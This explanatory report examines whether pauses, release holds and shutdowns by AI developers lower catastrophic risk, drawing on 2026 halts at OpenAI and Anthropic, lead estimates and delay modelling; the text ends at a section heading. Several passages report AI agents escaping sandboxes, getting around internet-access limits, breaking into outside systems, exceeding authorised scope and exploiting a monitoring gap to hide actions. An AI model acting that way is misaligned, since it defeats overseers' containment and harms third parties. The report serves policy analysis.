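# Does it reduce risk when an AI developer pauses or shuts down?

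## What does it mean for an AI developer to stop?

A few companies build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the strongest in China. People in the field call these models and companies the frontier. Some of those who run the companies think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because people misuse it or because humans lose control of it, and proposals to slow down or stop have circulated since 2023. But when one company stops, its competitors may carry on, so it isn't clear that stopping makes everyone else safer. The effect depends largely on what the company has stopped doing, and understanding that requires a rough idea of how it makes a model.

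### From pretraining to release

Development begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes vast amounts of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. This can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The developer then refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Next, the developer and outside groups test the model. Release to customers is the last step, and OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months before it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026).

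*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will use 7% in late 2026, while the share used for post-training (reinforcement learning and other refinement) will rise from about 5% to 55%. A company that stopped pretraining would then stop only a small part of its computing, but its next generation of models depends on that part.

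A developer can use an unreleased model to help train other models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a 2024 SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it back, using it to generate training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to help score that model's outputs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's February 2026 statement that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had helped its staff improve the training of later versions.

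If developers extend that practice far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which in turn build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this is starting to happen across the industry. He doesn't think today's AI can build its own successor, but he thinks AI may be able to in the near future, according to a second essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Others doubt all of this. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

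A developer can stop one stage of its work and continue the rest. It can withhold a model from customers while using it to write code for its successor. It can also delay pretraining while continuing to release products, as Anthropic did this autumn. According to Tech Trenches' chronology, the company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October and released two new models on 9 November.

### Kinds of halt

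Halts differ in what stops, for how long, who decides, what condition ends them, and whether outsiders can check. In a release hold, a developer keeps a finished model from the public but may continue working on it or its successors. A pause is a halt to a stated activity that the developer intends to resume. A waiting period bars the use of a new model to help build more capable ones for a set time after training. A moratorium stops a whole class of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A shutdown permanently ends a developer's work on advanced AI, even if the company continues in another business.

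A developer can decide on its own to stop. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may do research on future capabilities.

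Governments can also make a developer stop. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounted day by day in *AI #173*. Joint action by rivals is mostly still at the proposal stage. OpenAI has suggested that developers publish the perplexity of their pretrained models (how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) and use it as a shared measure of speed, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Amodei has also sketched four levels of restraint that the United States and China might agree on, up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would shut down if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

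| Halt | What stops | How long | Who decides | What ends it | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Public release | Open-ended | OpenAI | OpenAI's judgement | The missing release, yes; internal use, no |
| Pause (Anthropic's next model) | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Hardly |
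| Waiting period (Anthropic) | A new model's work on future capabilities | 14 days per model | Anthropic | The calendar | Only from inside |
| Government order (Fable 5, Mythos 5) | Access to two models | Until a fix | The White House | A fix that officials accept | Yes, customers lose access |
| Moratorium (proposed) | Frontier development in both countries | Not settled | The United States and China | Terms of an agreement | Not with present methods |
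| Shutdown (promised, on a condition) | All work on advanced AI | For good | Anthropic | Nothing | Mostly |

Pacing, the word that has dominated the debate since September, is different from stopping. It means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei states explicitly that it does not mean halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more precisely as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. In a cruder definition relayed in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

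Critics object most to how a pause ends and how it is checked. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is ready. It still believes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The White House order had an end condition that others could read, but it may have been impossible to meet. Officials wanted Anthropic to block a trick that got the model to find security flaws by asking it to repair code. Mowshowitz argues that no model can be good at writing secure code without that ability.

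Checking is even harder from outside the company, because a data centre that trains its own successor looks exactly like one that answers questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this and have let evaluators in, but without the full access they promised. For now, the public can't verify most of the dates.

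### The counterfactual question

The effect of a halt is the difference between the risk if the developer halts and the risk if it carries on, including the effects of whatever rivals, customers and governments would do differently in each case. If R is the probability of a catastrophe by some date, the effect is R(halt) − R(no halt), and a negative result means that the halt made people safer. AI can become more dangerous after a halt even if the halt helped, because other developers keep working. Nobody can observe both cases, so every estimate depends on assumptions about how others would respond.

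In the second essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's existence by arguing that a careful company could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Even if that's right, it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should pause, because the company has options between leading and not existing, such as deliberately trailing the leaders. Amodei acknowledges that a company that isn't in the lead can still raise the industry's standards, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

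### Five channels

A halt changes R through five channels, the most direct of which is the developer's own systems. A model that nobody has trained can't be stolen or escape. But the effect depends on which stage of development the developer halts. KTVU's list of this year's incidents includes models from Anthropic, Google and Meta that broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and a hold on releases would not have prevented any of those break-ins.

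Displacement usually makes a halt less effective at reducing risk. Customers, staff and investors may leave for rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, the risk moves to them and may grow. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But withholding releases can also slow followers, because they learn from a leader's released models, including by training on the models' outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

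A pause can also gain time for safety work. Amodei judges any slowdown by what one would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive in any serious way. He argues that researchers can learn so much from today's models that a coordinated slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But one company's six-week pause gains time for the public only if it delays the first dangerous systems anywhere, and overhang, the unused means of progress that build up during a pause, can reduce that gain.

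A halt also sends a signal to others. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic held back its first Claude shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly for fear of starting a race, and did so at a real commercial cost. He also said that other companies followed within months when Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Amodei is an interested party, and only the policy example shows rivals following Anthropic's lead. Holding back Claude left the opening to OpenAI, and the race started anyway.

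Finally, the world may lose the developer's safety research and its influence over rivals and lawmakers. A shutdown ends nearly all of both, but a short pause may end neither and can even increase safety research. Mathur reported that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during its delay. How much the loss matters depends on one's opinion of the developer's research and influence. Mowshowitz considers the safety standard that Anthropic invites others to match "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company's example also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

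A developer that shuts down removes the risk from its own models but can still raise total risk. In an invented example, its models account for three percentage points of risk, closing would add two points at less careful rivals, and the loss of its safety research would add another two. Closing would then raise total risk by one point. If closing added only one point at rivals, total risk would stay the same.

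### How close the competitors are

Displacement and time gained both depend on the lead, which is the time a follower would need to match the leader's current capability. Amodei's figures from November 2026, as Mathur relays them, are a few months between the leading US companies and six to 12 months between US and Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) stays closer to his wording, in which US developers are "rarely more than" that far ahead, so the figures are usual upper limits.

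Independent estimates for China mostly fall in or near this range. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate uses data through December 2025, but later scores are consistent with it. In Epoch AI's table to June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May, close to the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored six months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, as CFR noted.

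Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared the best closed models with models that anyone can download, which include many of the strongest Chinese ones. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on public ones. Release dates may also understate the US lead, because US companies wait longer to release finished models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for that reason.

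The same Epoch table supports Amodei's claim for the top US developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came within a point of both rivals' best models in February. In April, Meta was about four months behind. The claim fits xAI poorly, because its Grok 4.3 Beta, also from April, scored below GPT-5 from the previous August.

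First place among AI models has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly that long. The American lead over China allows a longer delay, and Amodei treats that lead as the limit on how far American companies can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how large it would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

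## What have AI developers halted so far, and what followed?

AI developers have held back model releases for safety reasons since at least 2019, but the early cases didn't involve stopping training. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted training too. Most public information about these training halts comes from the two companies, because outsiders can see when a model is released but usually can't see when its training stops or starts.

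### Two early release holds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then the hold had failed to keep a model of that size from the public, because two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica in August. The staged release still gave researchers some months to study how people might misuse such a model.

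Withholding a model would delay copyists for longer today. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Two graduates couldn't train such a model themselves, but a well-funded competitor could.

In 2022, Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public, partly to avoid starting a race. Its competitor OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls the first ChatGPT a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), but it was still enough to start the race. Anthropic's restraint could hardly have influenced OpenAI's decision, because Anthropic explained it publicly only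 later.

### Mythos and Fable

The table lists the main halts that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves in 2026, with the reasons they gave.

| Developer | What stopped | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Models reached outside systems during tests |
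| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model got around limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, or longer | Security and alignment |
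| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic | New models' work on future capabilities | 14 days per model | Time for humans to study each model |

The longest completed hold was on Mythos, Anthropic's top model at the time. Anthropic announced it in April, called it too dangerous for the public and restricted access. An unauthorised group gained access the same day, according to Tech Trenches. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

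Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which matches Claude Fable 5, in the middle of the hold. But we can't tell from the scores how far ahead Anthropic would have been if it had released Mythos in February. OpenAI had presumably begun work on GPT-5.5 Pro before it knew about the hold, so Anthropic's main loss was time as the sole leader. That is a commercial loss, and it doesn't show whether the public was any safer during those four months.

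A release hold keeps ordinary customers away from a model, but as the unauthorised access shows, it doesn't protect anyone from people who get past the access controls. Anthropic later said that one reason for delaying its next model was to improve protection against theft.

The White House used export controls to force the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, so the suspension isn't evidence of Anthropic's own restraint.

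Companies also hold models back for business reasons. SemiAnalysis reported that in 2024, instead of selling Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic used it to improve a smaller model. The motive was apparently commercial. A model may also be delayed because it performs badly or costs too much to run, and outsiders can easily mistake the delay for caution. A delay counts as restraint only if the company accepted it for safety, and often only the company knows its reasons.

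### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI paused training twice in three months. In July, its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower halt, in which the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

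OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and put the engineers to work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Few companies have given a figure for the ordinary work they gave up for security, though this one covers engineering projects and not model training.

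The August work left at least one serious gap. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run, an agent in a training exercise got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to find others.

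Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause was probably a little shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the affected run. Some reports are unclear about its cause. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to other incidents, but OpenAI named the 20 September incident as its reason. The cause matters for judging the pause, because a company that stops over a newly found hole in its defences has something specific to fix.

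During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that widely used web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The pause therefore helped people outside OpenAI, and this benefit didn't depend on what its competitors did.

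This halt gave outsiders more to check than any other in 2026. It had conditions for ending, a restart date and at least one result that other engineers could examine. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's wider defences from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers hadn't verified the patches.

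OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. The company added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The disadvantage may well have been real, but the pause lasted 11 days, which is short compared with the roughly seven weeks that the median leading model has held first place.

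OpenAI was still in that pause on 28 September, when news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held back only the release, so it may still use the model in-house.

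### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's summer halts also followed failures in testing. Four of its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The halts lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

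Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. His criticism about controls is the more serious one, because a pause can end without any new safeguard in place.

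One outside measurement suggests that Anthropic's development remained fast through this period. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without its summer halts, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a company can evidently stop its riskiest experiments for some weeks and still develop faster overall than it did the year before.

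The measures Amodei announced on 30 November reach further into development because they include a pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment (how reliably a model behaves as people intend) and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

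In the meantime, Anthropic is setting up new computing systems that should make its model weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Before the announcement, the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work for an indefinite period, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

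The hold on general release lasts until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold, so customers already had new versions of its best models. The hold will cost Anthropic more if rivals release something better while it is holding back a finished model.

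The 14-day waiting period is the smallest of the November measures, and Amodei calls it an experiment. It covers only research on future capabilities, so a new model can do safety, alignment and security work immediately. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as which, and that Amodei didn't say who would check that the wait is observed or whether anyone would publish a log. The distinction is also hard to draw, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and researchers could describe it as either safety or capabilities work.

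Even a short wait conflicts with the company's commercial plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as describing a business built on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve such self-improvement. (An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.) He also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would take its other pacing measures only if the whole industry joined in. The November measures are a modest exception to that reading, since Anthropic adopted them without waiting for other companies. They're also much weaker than what Anthropic asks of others, because Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

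### Can outsiders check the November delay?

The best evidence that Anthropic delayed anything is still its S-1, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. On 26 October the company told investors that it had postponed pretraining its next base model by over a month. The timing makes this more credible, because Anthropic disclosed the delay before November, when it says the run should have begun, and so wasn't excusing a start it had already missed.

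Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before the November announcement. In October its S-1 listed the delay among the risks to investors, as NDTV reported. Five weeks later Amodei presented the same delay as an example for the industry. The S-1 gave the purpose as protecting Anthropic's weights and intellectual property from theft, and Amodei's essay added alignment. Anthropic may have widened its plans, or its lawyers may have listed only what mattered to investors.

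Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. To outsiders, that ordinary gap between large runs would look the same as a pause. This worry is more plausible if, as SemiAnalysis estimates, pretraining takes only about 7% of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, because Anthropic could then postpone a run and keep nearly all its chips busy. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its results may improve the postponed run.

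Others in the same discussion defended the company. Jacob Young argued that after such a public statement, someone inside would expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. That's a good argument against an outright lie, but a weaker one against the company presenting a delay as a pause when it would have happened anyway, because few employees could prove that it would have. Roger Dearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices Anthropic was making, including moving researchers to safety. The transfers are probably better evidence than the date, because more than 100 people would know if they hadn't happened, and a company that wants to build models quickly loses those researchers' work on them.

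Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, Nolan reported. Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours spread that Anthropic had found ways to break encryption with AI. The company hasn't confirmed them, and some experts think they're overblown or mistaken. The delay may still be genuine, since pressure can also lead a company to make real changes.

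After Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the index provider MSCI added the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced funds that track them to buy it. Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

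An embedded evaluator could settle much of this dispute by recording a run's planned start in advance and inspecting the computing logs afterwards. METR was still embedded at Anthropic when the company disclosed the delay to investors, so such a check was possible in principle. Without one, there is evidence that Anthropic put off a large training run, but not that its progress slowed by six weeks. No one can judge the results yet, because the delay runs until at least January.

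### What rivals and customers did

Competitors kept releasing models during these halts, and so did the companies that had halted. The Washington Post noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models despite their public calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, whose coverage is hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

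The dates don't support the idea that Google used those releases to take advantage of Anthropic's delay. Google announced a Gemini 4 model called Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. That was almost four weeks before Anthropic disclosed its delay. Since training alone can take months, Google was probably well into its work on the series before it could have known that Anthropic would wait. Similarly, Anthropic could not have built Claude Opus 5.5 in response to OpenAI's pause, because it launched the model on 22 September, only two days after the incident that led to the pause.

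A rival can respond to a halt in ways that release dates don't show. It might buy more chips, hire the halted company's staff or cut its own testing short. It might also feel less pressure to hurry, because its competitor's next model will arrive later than expected. The Gemini 4 releases are consistent with Google ignoring the halts, speeding up to exploit them, or moving more slowly than it would have without them. Finding out which happened would require comparing Google's plans from before the halts with what it did afterwards.

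Customers' spending would be better evidence of displacement. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers that poor by the company's own standards and thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. The quarter includes Anthropic's summer halts, but none of the explanations he offers involves a halt. He says that Fable had problems with data retention, people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also blame a seasonal dip in use.

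The comparison with OpenAI makes displacement look even less likely as the cause. OpenAI paused training in both August and September, but it was Anthropic that lost ground. Customers pay for the models they can use today, so a training pause doesn't affect them until the next model is late. A release hold could lose a company customers sooner, but Amodei described his loss on Mythos as part of a lead and gave no figure for it.

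The suspension of Fable 5 would make a better test than any of the voluntary halts, because customers lost the model suddenly and for a reason unrelated to its quality. An analyst could compare the same customers' spending before, during and after the suspension. The data would need to cover several weeks and more than one platform, because a customer who switches for a day may come back. The result would still apply best to halts that take away a product people already use. If Anthropic loses customers because of the November delay, the loss should show up only in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been on sale.

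## How much does one developer's pause delay dangerous AI?

Suppose the leading developer would reach some dangerous capability in T months, and its nearest rival would reach the same point L months later. The leader now stops all its work for P months while the rival carries on exactly as before. The leader then gets there at T + P and the rival at T + L. The danger begins when either of them arrives, so the pause puts it off by the smaller of P and L:

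delay = min(P, L)

If the follower pauses instead, the leader still builds the first dangerous system at time T, so the delay is zero. The follower's models stay weaker for a while, which may have some benefit. The delay does not depend on T, so in this simple case a pause gains the same amount of time whether the danger is three years or three months away.

If a developer with a 30-day lead pauses for 42 days, its rival catches up after 30 days. The pause therefore delays dangerous AI by 30 days, and the last 12 days only put the developer behind. If the lead is 90 days, the same pause delays dangerous AI by the full 42 days, and the developer is still 48 days ahead when it resumes.

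Both leads are within the few months that Amodei says separate the top American companies. Public scores can't show which company is ahead, because the companies also have unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and hadn't released when METR reported on the company in November. If Anthropic had only a 50% chance of being first, and a one-month lead if it was, a complete six-week stop would delay dangerous AI by 15 days on average.

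### When rivals respond

The leader's pause may slow a rival down or speed it up. If the rival loses s days (negative if it gains time), the delay becomes min(P, L + s). The table shows the results for a six-week pause, using invented figures for the rival's response.

| Lead before the pause | Rival's speed during the pause | Delay to dangerous AI | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Unchanged | 30 days | Rival 12 days ahead |
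| 90 days | Unchanged | 42 days | Leader 48 days ahead |
| 30 days | A third slower | 42 days | Leader 2 days ahead |
| 30 days | 20% faster | About 22 days | Rival about 20 days ahead |

Rivals slow down if they depend on the leader for ideas or training data. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American models so closely, which implies that they depend heavily on those models. Anthropic also thinks its methods would help others. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report partly because publishing the causes of its speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only reason to keep it secret.

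A pause in training doesn't cut off this help quickly, because rivals can still learn from the leader's papers and from models it has already trained. They would lose nothing until the postponed model's original release date, which could be months away, while a hold on releases would affect them sooner.

Staff and funding that move to rivals have the opposite effect, which can outlast the pause. Suppose the new staff make a rival permanently 20% faster. The rival starts 30 days behind the leader's old schedule and gains one day in every five, so it catches up after 150 days. From then on, dangerous AI arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. T therefore matters in this case, because the pause delays dangerous AI that is two months away but hastens it if it is a year away. However, a six-week pause gives people little reason to leave, so it seems unlikely to make a rival permanently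 20% faster. That is a more realistic worry for a halt with no end date.

### Why postponing a training run gains so little

The simple case assumed a complete stop, but Anthropic's November measures let most of its research continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimates for each measure. The median estimate is that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

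Lifland estimates how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates AI research and development. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. If a developer kept the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, when AI increasingly speeds up its own development, it would delay SAR by a median of about 2 weeks and TED-AI by about 4 weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would delay SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months.

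These figures come from a simulation of AI research in which AI models improve through more computing and better methods. Finding better methods takes labour to write code and choose experiments, and chips to run the experiments. As the models improve, they take over the coding and later choosing the experiments, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. Progress therefore depends on how good the current models are at research, and a policy slows progress by withholding either better models or chips.

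Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks withholds only one model for that time. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, researchers lose 4.2 days of work at the old speed over the 42 days without it, which they can make up in just under four days once they have the model. They also have six more weeks to improve the methods for the postponed run, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would have trained in November. This isn't AI Futures' own calculation, but it shows how a six-week delay in training can delay research by only a few days.

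The delay may speed up some research by freeing chips. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that the speed of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. By this rule, if Anthropic could run 10% more experiments on the idle chips, research would go about 4% faster, which would make up almost two days over the six weeks.

A waiting period slows a developer more than a one-time pause of the same length because it applies to each new model. With a two-week wait, researchers always work with models at least two weeks behind the best one, and this becomes a bigger handicap as development speeds up. If research ran at ten times today's speed, a model 14 days out of date would lack improvements that now take 140 days. That helps explain why the same wait delays TED-AI, the later milestone, by about twice as much as SAR.

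Lifland's estimate of 60 to 90 days rests on an assumption he calls generous, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could stay under that threshold by improving its research model in small steps, and the wait would then cause much less delay. If only one company waits, the limit from the simple case also applies, because a rival a month behind would catch up before a two-month wait ended.

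These figures are very uncertain, since they are medians of wide distributions and the model itself has changed a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the modelling moved the group's median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025. The estimate of 2 to 3 days can be more precise than that date because it is the difference between two runs of the same simulation, and many errors in the date affect both runs equally. An error in how much AI speeds up research doesn't cancel in the same way, because that speed-up determines how much delay a missing model causes.

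The AI Futures Project calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so a finding that six weeks is far too little suits its case. But Lifland calls even the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is too low. Someone trying to belittle Anthropic's measures would be unlikely to volunteer either point.

Postponing a single run also has little effect in a model with quite different assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out the possibility that AI could accelerate its own development through software alone. It forecasts the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If the growth of computing halves, the growth of that length halves too. Moving one run from November to January doesn't change how fast a company adds computing, so in this model it would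 cause a temporary lag without changing the trend. The two models' predictions differ much more for a company that kept its chips fixed and let its AI models do the research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

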